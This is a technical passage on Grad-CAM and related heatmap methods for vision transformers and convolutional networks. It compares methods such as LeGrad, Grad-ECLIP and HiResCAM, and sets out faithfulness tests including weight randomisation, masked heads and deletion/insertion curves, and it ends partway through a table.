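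Wall and colleagues count well over 100 plausible Grad-CAM maps for one image and one ViT-B/16, depending on the block, the position within it and the source of the weights. In their example, maps from middle blocks often looked more convincing than those from the last one, and some maps looked almost inverted. They examined 175 papers that apply Grad-CAM or similar methods to transformers. Of these, 101 cited only methods designed for convolutional networks, and only 26 justified their adaptation or explicitly relied on an earlier one. Unless a paper reports the layer and the source of the weights, readers can't reproduce its map or tell whether the researchers chose it because it looked convincing.

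### Tokens that no longer describe their patch

In a convolutional network, a cell depends mostly on pixels near its centre, which justifies drawing its value there. Attention has no built-in preference for nearby pixels. A token can take in information from the other side of the image in the first block, and after several blocks the token for a patch of sky may carry information about a dog. The addition steps preserve some of the token's original content, but that content may not remain the main part. Karjauv's experiment with covered objects showed this mixing in Swin and MaxViT.

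Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2024), in *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, found an extreme form of it. Some tokens in uniform background areas had unusually large norms (the overall size of a token's numbers). In DINOv2, a transformer that learns from unlabelled images, most patch tokens had norms below 100, but 2.37% were above 150. The older DINO model had no such outliers.

Darcet and colleagues tested what these tokens contained by training simple classifiers to recognise the whole image from a single token. The classifiers were much more accurate with an outlier than with an ordinary patch token, although the outliers had lost information about their own patches. Darcet and colleagues suggest that large, well-trained models learn to recognise redundant patches and reuse their tokens to store and process global information.

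A bright spot in an empty sky can therefore mark a token that the network relied on but still mislead readers about the image, because the information in that token came from elsewhere. Large norms make the problem worse for methods that multiply by the activations. Taking the tokens after a normalisation reduces the difference in size but does not restore the lost information.

Darcet and colleagues propose adding a few register tokens, which belong to no patch and which the network can use for this storage instead. The program discards them at the end and must also leave them out when it arranges the patch tokens in a grid. *ViT-5* (2026) includes four registers by default and reports that they suppress background artefacts in its attention maps.

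Registers normally require training a new model. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) traces the outliers to a small set of neurons and adds registers to an existing model at test time, which perform comparably to trained ones. This helps with models that are too expensive to retrain, but the resulting map describes the modified network rather than the original.

Users can look for outliers by plotting the norm of every patch token over the image. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (2026) defines outliers as the tokens with the top 2% of norms in each model. This threshold makes models with different scales comparable, but it finds outliers in every model, so the size of the gap between the outliers and the other tokens matters too.

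### LeGrad: differentiating the attention weights

Bousselham, Boggust and colleagues (2024), in *LeGrad*, use the attention weights as the grid instead of the tokens. For every block, their method

1. averages the block's output tokens and passes the result to the classifier to get a score,
2. differentiates this score with respect to the attention weights and sets negative gradients to zero,
3. averages the gradients over all the tokens that receive information, which leaves one value for each patch that supplied it.

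It then averages the blocks' maps and rescales the result.

LeGrad displays the score's gradient with respect to the attention weights, without multiplying it by an activation. Displaying a gradient alone usually confuses sensitivity with contribution, but this gradient already contains a product. An attention layer outputs attention weight times value, so the gradient with respect to the weight is the value times the score's gradient with respect to the output. It measures how much the score would rise per unit of extra attention to a patch. In the two-patch example, the gradients are 1 and 3, while the actual contributions are 0.8 and 0.6. A patch can therefore be bright even if its attention weight is small.

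The table compares LeGrad with other methods on a ViT-B/16 version of CLIP. CheferCAM weights the attention by its gradients and multiplies the results across blocks. TextSpan compares intermediate features with the text. The overlap columns show how well each method's heatmaps match labelled objects in ImageNet and OpenImages. The last two accuracy columns show the model's average accuracy as Bousselham and colleagues hid the image piece by piece, starting with either the dimmest or the brightest areas of the heatmap.

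| Method | Overlap, ImageNet (%) | Overlap, OpenImages (%) | Accuracy, dimmest hidden first (higher is better) | Accuracy, brightest hidden first (lower is better) | Images per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 44.50 | 8.72 | 45.26 | 22.86 | 108 |
| CheferCAM | 47.47 | 5.87 | 49.28 | 17.70 | 21 |
| TextSpan | 40.26 | 9.44 | 52.81 | 14.26 | 3.8 |
| LeGrad | 58.66 | 48.38 | 52.27 | 13.97 | 96 |

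LeGrad matches TextSpan on the hiding tests and runs about 25 times as fast. It scores far higher than Grad-CAM on OpenImages, even though Bousselham and colleagues searched for Grad-CAM's best layer. But they used a threshold of 0.5 to turn every heatmap into a segment, and Choe and colleagues had shown that a fixed threshold can favour some methods over others.

Grad-CAM's results on the hiding tests also look unstable. With the dimmest areas hidden first, its accuracy was 45.26 when it explained the correct class and 32.01 when it explained the predicted class. For the other class-specific methods, the two figures differed by about two points or less. LeGrad did better than Grad-CAM in both cases, but the size of its lead is uncertain.

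### Grad-ECLIP and matching images with text

CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, trained to produce similar outputs for images and captions that belong together. A map can explain this similarity score by showing which parts of an image match "dog", "holding" or a whole sentence.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Grad-ECLIP*, build the map from the last attention layer of the image encoder. The class token's attention output is a weighted sum of the patches' values, and their formula follows this sum:

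map at patch i = ReLU(the sum over channels of channel weight × spatial weight of patch i × value of patch i).

The channel weight is the gradient of the similarity with respect to the class token's attention output. If the spatial weight were the softmax attention weight, the products would split a linear approximation of the similarity among the patches. In the two-patch example, the map's values would be 0.8 and 0.6.

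Zhao and colleagues found that the softmax put nearly all the weight on a few patches, so the maps looked like raw attention. They replaced the softmax with the match between query and key, rescaled from 0 to 1. This reveals more of the object, but it also assigns importance to patches that had little weight in the class token's attention.

They tested the method on CLIP's ViT-B/16. For deletion and insertion, they averaged CLIP's accuracy while removing or adding the first half of the pixels. The last two columns use objects outlined in ImageNet photographs.

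| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Insertion minus deletion | Brightest point on the object (%) | Share of brightness on the object (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.383 | 0.249 | −0.134 | 12.2 | 13.2 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.342 | 0.268 | −0.074 | 18.5 | 31.5 |
| CLIPSurgery | 0.312 | 0.383 | 0.070 | 57.6 | 39.8 |
| Grad-ECLIP, no spatial weight | 0.254 | 0.372 | 0.118 | 83.6 | 44.1 |
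| Grad-ECLIP | 0.246 | 0.384 | 0.137 | 89.0 | 60.0 |

Even a random order should get a negative difference between insertion and deletion, because the test stops halfway. The deletion images always keep at least half their pixels, and the insertion images never have more than half. Grad-CAM's negative difference therefore does not mean that it did worse than chance. Grad-ECLIP still leads by a large margin, and it takes only 0.0165 seconds per image, compared with 0.0114 for Grad-CAM.

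Only a small part of that lead on insertion and deletion comes from the spatial weight, so the rest must come from using the values and the class token's own gradient. The poor result for raw attention also makes sense if the class token attends mainly to tokens that store global information. Attention would then correctly show which tokens it used, but removing the pixels beneath them would have little effect on the output.

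Merging attention heads weakens Grad-ECLIP as an explanation of CLIP. The original attention layer has several heads, each computing its own attention weights from a share of the channels, but Zhao and colleagues merge them into one to make the map. They report that the original heads also highlight an object's surroundings, while the merged version focuses on the object itself. The cleaner map may therefore leave out context that CLIP used.

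Other models, such as BLIP in its image–text matching mode, combine text and image inside the network through cross-attention, in which each word collects information from the image patches. Wall and colleagues describe how to make a separate map for each word. In each attention head, a word's attention weights form a grid over the patches. The program averages the gradient over each grid, multiplies the grid by that average and adds up the results. Later outputs of the cross-attention layer have one entry per word instead of one per patch, so they do not form a grid. In their BLIP example, the choice of layer changed the maps substantially.

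### Whether plain Grad-CAM remains competitive

Plain Grad-CAM is a reasonable choice for many transformer classifiers, but specialised methods do much better on CLIP. Nishankar and colleagues compared 13 methods on eight image classifiers, using the same 1,000 ImageNet photographs. The table shows how often Grad-CAM's brightest point fell inside the object's box, and what share of the map's total brightness fell on the object itself. It also includes, for comparison, VarGrad, a pixel method that measures how much the gradient varies when noise changes the image.

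| Network | How positions exchange information | Grad-CAM, brightest point in the box (%) | Grad-CAM, brightness on the object (%) | VarGrad, brightness on the object (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Convolution | 98 | 58 | 58 |
| ViT-B/16 | Attention over the whole image | 93 | 56 | 40 |
| Swin-B | Attention within windows | 100 | 51 | 39 |
| PVT-v2 | Attention to a reduced grid | 84 | 43 | 53 |
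| MaxViT-S | Attention within blocks and across a sparse grid | 100 | 60 | 44 |
| MobileViT-v2 | Convolution and attention | 100 | 55 | 55 |
| EfficientViT-B1 | Linear attention | 70 | 39 | 54 |
| EfficientViT-B2 | Linear attention | 55 | 27 | 57 |

The boxes are large, so a random point would fall inside one about 61% of the time. The share of brightness on the object is more informative, since its chance level is only 18%. By that measure, Grad-CAM did about as well on ViT-B/16 as on ResNet-50, and on three of the transformers it was the best of the six methods tested. Nishankar and colleagues' two faithfulness measures did not reliably separate the 11 methods that work on every network, so this comparison mainly shows how well the methods find objects.

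Grad-CAM failed on both sizes of EfficientViT, whose linear attention replaces the usual softmax with a formula that needs less computation. Nishankar and colleagues attribute the failure to linear attention spreading features more evenly over the grid, an effect they measured on 20 images. That is plausible, but both networks come from the same family, so another part of their shared design could be responsible.

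Results for one method don't carry over to closely related methods either. On ViT-B/16, the brightest point in Grad-CAM++'s maps was in the box only 49% of the time, and the maps changed far more than Grad-CAM's when the image changed slightly. Nishankar and colleagues blame a denominator that comes close to zero under global attention, a weakness Lerma and Lucas had already described. Transformer tokens can have negative activations, which makes the problem worse.

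Papers on newer methods often leave plain Grad-CAM out of their comparisons. *What Helps—and What Hurts* (2026) presents BiCAM, which shows evidence both for and against a class. In a test that removed patches in order of importance, BiCAM scored 0.382 on ImageNet, compared with 0.369 for AGCAM, an earlier CAM method for transformers, and 0.269 for attention rollout, which multiplies attention weights across blocks. On PASCAL VOC photographs with two object classes, BiCAM led AGCAM by more, 0.463 to 0.427.

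The evidence against Grad-CAM is stronger for CLIP. In Zhao and colleagues' test, only 31.5% of the heatmap's brightness fell on the object, compared with 56% for the ViT-B/16 classifier in Nishankar and colleagues' benchmark. The two networks have the same basic architecture, but Zhao's team took features from just before the last block's first normalisation and Nishankar's team took them from just after it. The difference in scores may therefore come from CLIP's training, or from outlier tokens that the normalisation would have reduced. Testing Grad-CAM on CLIP with features taken after the normalisation would help to separate these explanations.

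## Testing whether a map is faithful to the model

Many comparisons of methods for transformers measured how well a heatmap matches the object's location. A heatmap can match it well and still be wrong about what the network used. Faithfulness tests instead change the network or the image and record how the map or the output changes.

| Test | What the user changes | Sign of failure | What a pass leaves open |
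|---|---|---|---|
| Weight randomisation | Replaces trained weights with random ones | The map stays the same | Whether the map marks the right places |
| Label randomisation | Trains a second network on shuffled labels | The two networks' maps look alike | Whether the map marks the right places |
| Unseen region | Cuts part of the grid off from the head | The map highlights the cut-off part | Whether the map ranks the remaining cells correctly |
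| Deletion and insertion | Removes or restores pixels in order of brightness | The output responds no faster than with a random order | Whether the output responded to lost evidence or to a strange image |
| Retraining | Removes the brightest pixels from every image and trains a new network | The new network does as well as after random removal | Whether the original network used those pixels |

### Randomising the weights

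Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, start from a simple requirement. If a map explains what a network has learned, it should change when the network loses what it learned. They tested this in three ways:

- Cascading randomisation replaces the trained weights with random numbers, starting at the output and working down to the first layer. The user computes a new map after each step.
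- Independent randomisation does this to one layer at a time and leaves the others trained.
- Label randomisation trains the same architecture on images with shuffled labels until it gets more than 95% of them right. The network can only do this by memorising the images, so on new images it does no better than guessing.

The largest network they tested was an Inception v3 trained on ImageNet, which they randomised in 17 steps. They also used small networks trained on MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (clothing).

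Grad-CAM passed because its maps changed as the network lost its trained weights, and they became more disconnected in a network trained on shuffled labels. Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed because their maps stayed almost the same even when every layer was random. Adebayo and colleagues compare such maps to the output of an edge detector, which outlines the objects in a picture without using a network. Inception v3 has a pooled head, so HiResCAM would have produced the same heatmaps as Grad-CAM at the last convolutional layer.

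The first step of the cascade randomises only the last layer, which leaves Grad-CAM's feature maps intact but changes the weights that combine them. In the two-channel example, the trained class weights of 2 and 1 gave the map [[6,4],[1,5]]. Random weights of −1 and 3 give [[−3,5],[3,1]], and the rank correlation between the two signed maps is −0.8. But random weights of 4 and 1 give [[12,6],[1,9]], which ranks the cells exactly as before. An unchanged ranking is much less likely with hundreds of channels, but it is still worth repeating the test with several sets of random weights.

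### Criticism of the randomisation test

The result depends partly on how the user measures similarity. The 2018 paper's measures included the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares two pictures patch by patch. By that measure, Grad-CAM's maps for Inception v3 stayed about as similar to the originals as the maps from the two methods that failed.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, give the formula. For two patches P and Q, with small constants c1 and c2, it is

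SSIM = [(2 × mean(P) × mean(Q) + c1) / (mean(P)² + mean(Q)² + c1)] × [(2 × cov(P,Q) + c2) / (var(P) + var(Q) + c2)].

If both patches are zero everywhere, both fractions equal 1, the highest possible similarity. Grad-CAM's ReLU can leave large areas at zero, which may be why its maps received such high similarity scores.

Noise has the opposite effect. Two patches of independent random noise have a covariance of about zero, so their SSIM is also close to zero. Binder and colleagues prove that, among patches with given means and nonnegative covariance, zero covariance gives the lowest expected SSIM. A method that ignored the network and drew fresh noise each time would therefore get one of the best scores. Pixel gradients may do well on the test partly because they are noisy.

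Their other objection is that a faithful map should sometimes stay similar after weights are randomised. If the lower layers don't respond to a patch of plain water, the layers above them can't either, whether their weights are trained or random. Binder and colleagues kept the first layers of a VGG-16, randomised the rest, and computed maps with layer-wise relevance propagation. The surface of a lake and areas of grass stayed dark, while hats, fingers and the outline of a fish stayed visible. In a ResNet-34, the shortcut connections carry signals around a randomised layer. The class scores before and after randomisation were clearly correlated, so a faithful map should have kept some of its structure.

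The test's result also depends on the images. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, note that an MNIST image contains only a digit, so a trained network and a random one may both reasonably produce a map of the digit. They built tasks in which the two networks' maps should differ. In one, each image paired a small photograph from a first group of classes, such as an espresso, with one from a second group, such as a baboon, and only the first group determined the label. Guided Backpropagation highlighted the espresso for the trained network and both photographs for the random one. Both Guided Backpropagation and the plain gradient passed the test on these tasks, and Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the test may be too weak to separate the methods.

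Despite these criticisms, the basic requirement still holds. If a map stays the same after the network has lost all its trained weights and its output has changed completely, the map can't describe what the network had learned. A faithful map must therefore pass the test, but passing is far from enough to show that a map is faithful, because a map can depend on the weights in the wrong way. In the example with position-dependent weights, new weights would change the Grad-CAM map, but the map for the original weights still peaks in the wrong cell.

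A map can also change when the network is ruined but fail to reveal a smaller defect. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) flipped a tenth of the labels in a training set of birds and dogs. They then compared each mislabelled image's map with the map of the same image from a network that had learned the correct label. They tested several methods, including plain gradients but not Grad-CAM, and the SSIM between the two maps was at least 0.73 for every method.

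### A network that can't see part of the image

A stricter test needs a network for which part of the correct answer is known in advance. Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, built a VGG-16 that cannot use the bottom of its images. They removed the final max pooling so that the first fully connected layer received the 14 by 14 grid directly, then held that layer's weights for the bottom nine rows at zero throughout training on ImageNet.

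Only the top five rows can therefore affect the score. The centre of the fifth row is 72 pixels from the top of the image, and its 196-pixel receptive field extends 98 pixels below that, to pixel 170. The remaining 54 rows of pixels, 24% of the image, can't affect the output. The network still reached a top-5 accuracy of 87.0%, compared with 90.4% for a version without the mask.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues then made two sets of 100 images, with one image for each of 100 kinds of animal:

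- STACK-MIX joins the top 170 rows of one ImageNet photograph to the bottom 54 rows of another photograph of the same class.
- STACK-GEN contains pictures from an image generator of one animal stacked on top of another of the same kind, cropped so that the lower animal is mostly in the unseen strip.

Each score is the L2 norm of the heatmap within the unseen strip divided by the L2 norm of the whole heatmap. The table gives the average scores in percent, and the correct value is 0.

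| Method | STACK-MIX | STACK-GEN |
|---|---|---|
| HiResCAM | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Score-CAM | 19.9 | 18.5 |
| Ablation-CAM | 21.0 | 20.8 |
| Grad-CAM | 22.7 | 21.6 |
| XGrad-CAM | 23.8 | 22.8 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 28.8 | 28.5 |
| Opti-CAM | 32.7 | 32.0 |
| Eigen-CAM | 51.7 | 55.8 |

Opti-CAM searches for the channel weights that give the masked image the highest score. These ratios are not shares of the total brightness. A uniform heatmap would score about 49%, the square root of 0.24. Eigen-CAM therefore did no better than a uniform heatmap, as one might expect from a rule that ignores the head. Grad-CAM did much better, but it still highlighted places that had no effect on the score.

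### Why averaging fails here and a separate product doesn't

Grad-CAM multiplies every activation in a channel by the mean of that channel's gradients. In the masked network, 126 of each channel's 196 gradients are zero and the other 70 usually are not, so the mean is rarely zero. Grad-CAM uses the same mean in the bottom nine rows, so any channel that responds to the lower animal adds to or subtracts from the map there.

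HiResCAM uses each cell's own gradient instead of the mean. In the bottom nine rows, that gradient is zero for every channel, so the products and their sum are zero no matter how active the channels are.

For a small version of the experiment, take A1 = [[3,1],[0,2]] and A2 = [[0,2],[1,1]] and a head that ignores the bottom row:

G1 = [[2,−1],[0,0]] and G2 = [[0,1],[0,0]].

The top-left cell contributes 6 to the score of 7, and the top-right cell contributes 1. HiResCAM gives [[6,1],[0,0]]. Both channels have a mean gradient of 0.25, so Grad-CAM gives [[0.75,0.75],[0.25,0.75]]. In the Grad-CAM map, the bottom-right cell is as bright as the top-left one, although it can't affect the score.

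Score-CAM, Ablation-CAM, XGrad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ compute their weights differently, but they also apply one weight to a whole channel. LayerCAM was not in the comparison, but its formula also multiplies each activation by the gradient in the same cell, so it should give zero there too.

HiResCAM is right about the cells of a late layer, but a blank area in its heatmap doesn't always mean that the network ignored those pixels. The centres of the fifth and sixth rows of cells lie at pixel rows 72 and 88, so bilinear enlargement should fade the heatmap to zero by row 88 and leave everything below blank. Taimeskhanov and colleagues report exactly this, with rows 89 to 224 blank, or 61% of the image. But pixel rows 89 to 170 lie within the receptive fields of the top five rows of cells and can affect the score. About 37% of the image is therefore blank in the heatmap even though the network may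 have used it.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues also prove that Grad-CAM can be expected to make this mistake in a much simpler network before any training. The network has one convolutional layer with V filters, a ReLU, max pooling and one fully connected layer, whose weights for the bottom half of the grid are zero. The filters and the other weights are random, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation t. If V is greater than 20, the expected Grad-CAM value in a cell is at least

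((V − 20) / √V) × √(n / 16π) × t² × |m| / N,

where N and n are the numbers of cells before and after pooling, and |m| is the L2 norm of the image patch under the cell. This is positive for every patch that isn't completely black, including those in the unseen half.

This happens because the ReLU sets negative values to zero. With random weights, the weighted sum in an unseen cell is as likely to be negative as positive, so removing the negative values leaves a positive average. The theorem therefore describes an average over many random networks, and any one network may show nothing in a given unseen cell. The trained VGG is better evidence that the problem matters in practice.

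Even so, the experiment shows only that the error can happen; it doesn't measure how large the error usually is. Few heads ignore nine rows out of fourteen, and both sets of images were designed to include an animal in the unseen strip. In an ordinary ResNet, the pooled head weights every cell equally, so Grad-CAM can't make this mistake at the last convolutional layer.

Users can run a version of the test on their own network without retraining it. They multiply the feature maps by a grid of ones and zeros just before the head, then compute the explanation map for this altered network. Any positive value in a cell where the grid has a zero is an error. Checking the coarse map rather than the heatmap prevents enlargement and receptive fields from affecting the result.

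### Deletion and insertion

Cutting off part of the grid can expose false highlights, but it shows little about the places the network does use. Deletion and insertion test those places. In deletion, the user removes pixels from the image a few percent at a time, starting with those brightest in the heatmap, and records the probability of the class after each step. The deletion score is the area under the curve of probability against the fraction of pixels removed. Removing the pixels a good map ranks highest makes the probability fall early, so a lower score is better. Insertion starts from a blank or blurred image and restores the pixels in the same order. The probability should then rise early, so a higher score is better.

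The same procedure works on cells. In the earlier example with position-dependent weights, the cells contributed [[6,1],[1,0]] to a score of 8. Deleting them in the order of the HiResCAM map takes the score from 8 to 2, 1, 0 and 0. Grad-CAM's map was [[0,2],[1,1]], so deletion starts with the top-right cell and ends with the top-left one, and the score goes from 8 to 7, 6, 6 and 0. As fractions of the original score, the deletion areas are 0.22 for HiResCAM and 0.72 for Grad-CAM, and the insertion areas are 0.78 and 0.28. The two areas for each map add up to 1 because this head is linear. In a real network the two tests can disagree, for example when two parts of the image each contain enough evidence on their own.

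In *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data*, Ahmed and Syfullah (2026) used the curves to check whether a small convolutional network that recognises 38 hand signs relied on the hand or on the classroom behind it. The table shows the results for 200 test images.

| Order of pixels | Deletion area (lower is better) | Insertion area (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
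| Random | 0.211 | 0.605 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.110 | 0.774 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.081 | 0.888 |

Deleting pixels in the order Grad-CAM ranked them gave an area under the deletion curve about 2.6 times smaller than deleting them at random. Ahmed and Syfullah conclude that the network relies on the highlighted region as evidence. When they randomised the head and the last group of layers, the maps became nearly uniform. Grad-CAM++ produced tighter maps around the fingers but did worse on both the deletion and insertion curves, which they attribute to the network using the whole hand.

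The results clearly favour Grad-CAM's order over a random one, but the areas for the random order are odd. If both tests replace pixels in the same way, deleting a random 30% of the pixels gives the same kind of image as restoring a random 70%, so the two areas should be about equal. They are 0.211 and 0.605, which suggests that the tests used different replacements, although the paper describes a blurred baseline for both.

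Removing random pixels is also a weak control. Those pixels are scattered over the image, while the pixels removed using a heatmap form one connected region, so the two sets differ in shape as well as location. Removing a blob at the centre of the image, or using the heatmap of a different image, would be a fairer comparison.

### Unfamiliar images and retraining

Deleting pixels produces images unlike any in the network's training data. Blank patches have sharp edges that the network may treat as real. Blurring avoids these edges but leaves colours and rough shapes, so some evidence remains. With either method, the probability may fall because the image is strange rather than because the pixels are missing.

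Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AttributionLab*, measured this effect in a network whose weights they set by hand. The network counts the pixels of certain colours in an image, so they knew exactly which pixels mattered. They made two versions of it, one that ignores unfamiliar colours and one that reacts to them unpredictably. Then they ranked several attribution methods by each test and compared the rankings with the true ranking.

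| Test | Rank correlation with the truth, unfamiliar colours ignored | Rank correlation with the truth, unpredictable reaction |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| Insertion | 0.42 | 0.02 |

The network's reaction to unfamiliar colours made the insertion ranking useless. Even without that reaction, neither test closely reproduced the true ranking. Trained networks may react less strongly than this hand-built one, but their users have no true ranking to check the results against. Grad-CAM found most of the pixels that raised the hand-built network's score, although enlarging its map blurred it and lowered its precision.

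Another approach is to retrain the network on the altered images so that they are familiar to it. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026) describes a benchmark by Hooker and colleagues that does this after removing the highest-ranked pixels. If accuracy falls more than it does after removing random pixels, the highest-ranked pixels carried information about the class. Several methods did about as well as random rankings.

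However, retraining tests a new network, which can learn from evidence that the original ignored. If the classifier that recognised trains by the tracks were retrained without them, it could switch to the locomotive and stay accurate. A map that correctly highlighted the tracks would then fail the test. Retraining also takes far more computation than the other tests, since each combination of method and fraction of removed pixels needs its own network.

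### What the replacement did in a breast MRI study

Poolpol and colleagues tested how much the choice of replacement matters for a vision transformer that classifies breast MRI scans as showing no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant one. They deleted patches in four ways. Three replaced the patch with black, white or the lowest intensity in the scan. The fourth, attention masking, prevents the other tokens from attending to the patch, so the network works without it and no artificial pixels are added. The table shows deletion areas, where lower is better. Gradient Attention Rollout combines attention weights and gradients across the network's layers.

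| Order of patches | Black | Lowest intensity | White | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

Poolpol and colleagues stress that the ranking of methods changes with what replaces the removed patches. For the two best methods, the changes are too small to mean much, because their 95% confidence intervals overlap in every column. Black patches had a more striking effect, as no method clearly beat a random order with them, while attention masking separated Grad-CAM from random by 0.176.

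One likely reason is that just a few black patches made the network produce nearly the same output for every scan. If so, the average confidence over the three classes would be about one third, and all the values in that column are close to that. A user who tried only black patches would have concluded that none of the maps was faithful.

With attention masking, the random order had an insertion area of 0.505 and a deletion area of 0.512. A consistent replacement should give nearly equal areas for a random order.

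HiResCAM did worse than Grad-CAM on both tests with attention masking, with an insertion area of 0.583 compared with Grad-CAM's 0.637. The proof for HiResCAM doesn't cover this transformer, so keeping the gradient at each position doesn't necessarily help.

The study also shows that comparisons can mix methods that explain different things. Raw attention maps are the same for every class, while Grad-CAM explains one class at a time, which helps it in a test that tracks that class's probability. When Poolpol and colleagues averaged Grad-CAM's maps over the three classes, its deletion area rose from 0.336 to 0.475, which was worse than the 0.407 for the last layer's attention weights. HiResCAM's area rose only from 0.417 to 0.421.

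These results come from one network, which classified only 57% of the 116 test scans correctly. A map can be faithful to an inaccurate model, so the test is still valid, but the rankings may differ for a more accurate one.

### Ninety states of three networks

Göller, Amjad and colleagues (2026), in *How a Model's Architecture and Performance Influences Explainability*, examined whether maps become more faithful as a network improves. They trained three convolutional networks, VGG16, ResNet50 and the newer ConvNeXt-Tiny, on each of ten sets of 80 ImageNet classes, and used three of the sets for the evaluation. They kept ten checkpoints from each of the nine training runs on those sets, with accuracies between about 10% and 80%, for a total of 90 models.

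For Grad-CAM, the correlation between the map's values and the change in the prediction after removing pixels didn't rise or fall steadily with accuracy in any of the three architectures. Deletion and retraining scores did improve with accuracy for ResNet50 and ConvNeXt-Tiny. But these scores were measured only for CRAFT, a method that explains predictions through recurring visual concepts, so the improvement isn't evidence about Grad-CAM.

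Their randomisation scores for Grad-CAM were zero or very small at every level of accuracy. Taken literally, this means that randomising the weights changed the maps almost completely, so all 90 models would pass. Göller and colleagues suspect a known problem with applying these scores to gradient-based methods, and they consider the scores unsuitable for Grad-CAM. Even if they were suitable, the scores vary too little to rank the 90 models by how faithful their maps are.

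The same study also measured how much the maps changed in response to slight changes in the image. For Grad-CAM, this sensitivity rose strongly with accuracy in VGG16 and ResNet50, while ConvNeXt-Tiny had the most stable maps. According to the paper's abstract, explanations for the more complex networks become less sensitive during training, which doesn't match these results. Stability is not evidence of faithfulness, because a map that was the same for every image would be perfectly stable. A user therefore can't assume that a more accurate network has more faithful maps, and needs to test the network in question.

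### An order for running the tests

It makes sense to start with the tests that take the least computation and whose failures are clearest, and to run them on the exact weights of the system being explained, because a developer can train a network to keep its predictions but yield misleading maps. According to Taimeskhanov and colleagues, Heo, Joo and Moon did this with Grad-CAM.

1. Randomise the weights from the output downwards, with several sets of random numbers, and look at the signed maps as well as a similarity score. If the map hardly changes once every layer is random, discard the method.
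2. Mask part of the feature maps before the head, using an image with an object in that part. If the coarse map is positive in the masked cells, switch to a rule that keeps the gradient at each position.
3. Set the brightest cells to zero in the unmasked network, run the head again, and compare the fall in the score with the effect of zeroing the same number of dim cells. The image stays intact, although the head may still receive an unfamiliar combination of activations.
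4. Run deletion and insertion on the pixels with at least two replacements, and include a random order and a central blob as controls. For a transformer, make attention masking one of the replacements. If the winner depends on the replacement, the test hasn't settled which map is better.
5. Retrain only to compare methods over a whole dataset, and treat the result as evidence about where the class information lies rather than about what the original network used.

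## Comparing maps with objects, experts' markings and users' judgements

Many papers evaluate a map by comparing it with something people can see, such as the outline of an object or a radiologist's marking. The usual measure is intersection over union (IoU). A program keeps the region of the map above a threshold, then divides the area that region shares with the object by the total area the two cover. If the region and the object each cover 100 pixels and share 50, the IoU is 50/150, or about 33%.

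### Why overlap doesn't measure faithfulness

In the two-channel example with position-dependent weights, HiResCAM gave [[6,1],[1,0]] and Grad-CAM gave [[0,2],[1,1]]. Suppose the object fills every cell except the top-left one, and each map's region consists of the cells with at least half that map's maximum value. Grad-CAM's region then matches the object exactly, with an IoU of 100%, while HiResCAM's region is only the top-left cell, with an IoU of 0%. HiResCAM's map is still the correct one, because the top-left cell contributed 6 of the 8 points in the score.

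Draelos and Carin argue that researchers should never use IoU to judge whether an explanation is correct, because doing so assumes that the network uses the object itself to recognise it. For the classifier that identified trains by their tracks, an accurate map would highlight the tracks and get a low IoU, while a misleading map that highlighted the locomotive would get a high one. They make the same objection to asking people how well a map fits the object, because this amounts to estimating the IoU by eye.

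Overlap depends on both the network and the explanation method, so you can use it to learn about one if you already understand the other. Draelos and Carin accept it as evidence about the network when the method is proven to be exact. They measure it with IoU and treat low overlap as a sign that the network relies on the background. If you instead know which part of the image the network uses, low overlap with that part counts against the method.

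### Datasets with a known answer

In their 2020 study of debugging, Adebayo and colleagues created such a case by pasting every bird in a training set onto a sky and every dog onto a bamboo forest. The resulting network classified 97% of empty skies and bamboo forests as birds and dogs respectively, so it had learned to use the background.

They compared maps from 15 methods, none of them from the CAM family, with two reference maps for 190 images. The first reference gave equal importance to the whole background and none to the animal. Thirteen methods had a structural similarity to it of 0.44 to 0.70, and the other two scored below 0.08. The second reference weighted the background by each method's own map of the background without an animal. All 15 methods scored 0.78 to 0.98 against this reference, while random noise scored almost zero.

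The second reference makes the test easier because it compares each method partly with itself. VarGrad scored 0.075 on the first reference and 0.98 on the second. The first reference is also flawed, because the 97% figure shows that the background was enough for the network to choose a class, but not that the network ignored the animal. Putting birds in the forest and dogs in the sky would show which cue the network follows when the two conflict. Even in a controlled dataset, overlap is only as informative as the evidence about what the network used. The VGG-16 with a masked head provided firmer evidence, because its bottom rows of cells could not affect the score.

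### Grad-CAM's higher overlap and the crowd workers

Draelos and Carin's experiment shows that overlap can favour the less accurate map. They compared both methods' maps with 2,148 object outlines, using their two PASCAL VOC networks, on which HiResCAM is exact. They chose the best threshold for each method, class and network. Grad-CAM had a higher average IoU than HiResCAM on both networks, with 31.8% against 29.1% for the ResNet-34 variant and 29.4% against 28.9% for the DenseNet-121 variant.

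They also showed crowd workers the two maps side by side for 250 image-class pairs, using the ResNet-34 variant. The workers didn't know which method produced which map. They judged which highlight was bigger, which was smoother or rounder, and which focused more on the named object, and could also call the two maps equal. Five workers answered each question, for a total of 3,750 answers from 42 workers.

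Users more often judged Grad-CAM's maps to be smoother or rounder for all 20 classes, bigger for 16 and more focused on the object for 18. For some of the classes, the table compares the answers about focus with the measured overlap, both as percentages.

| Class | IoU, Grad-CAM | IoU, HiResCAM | Grad-CAM more focused | HiResCAM more focused |
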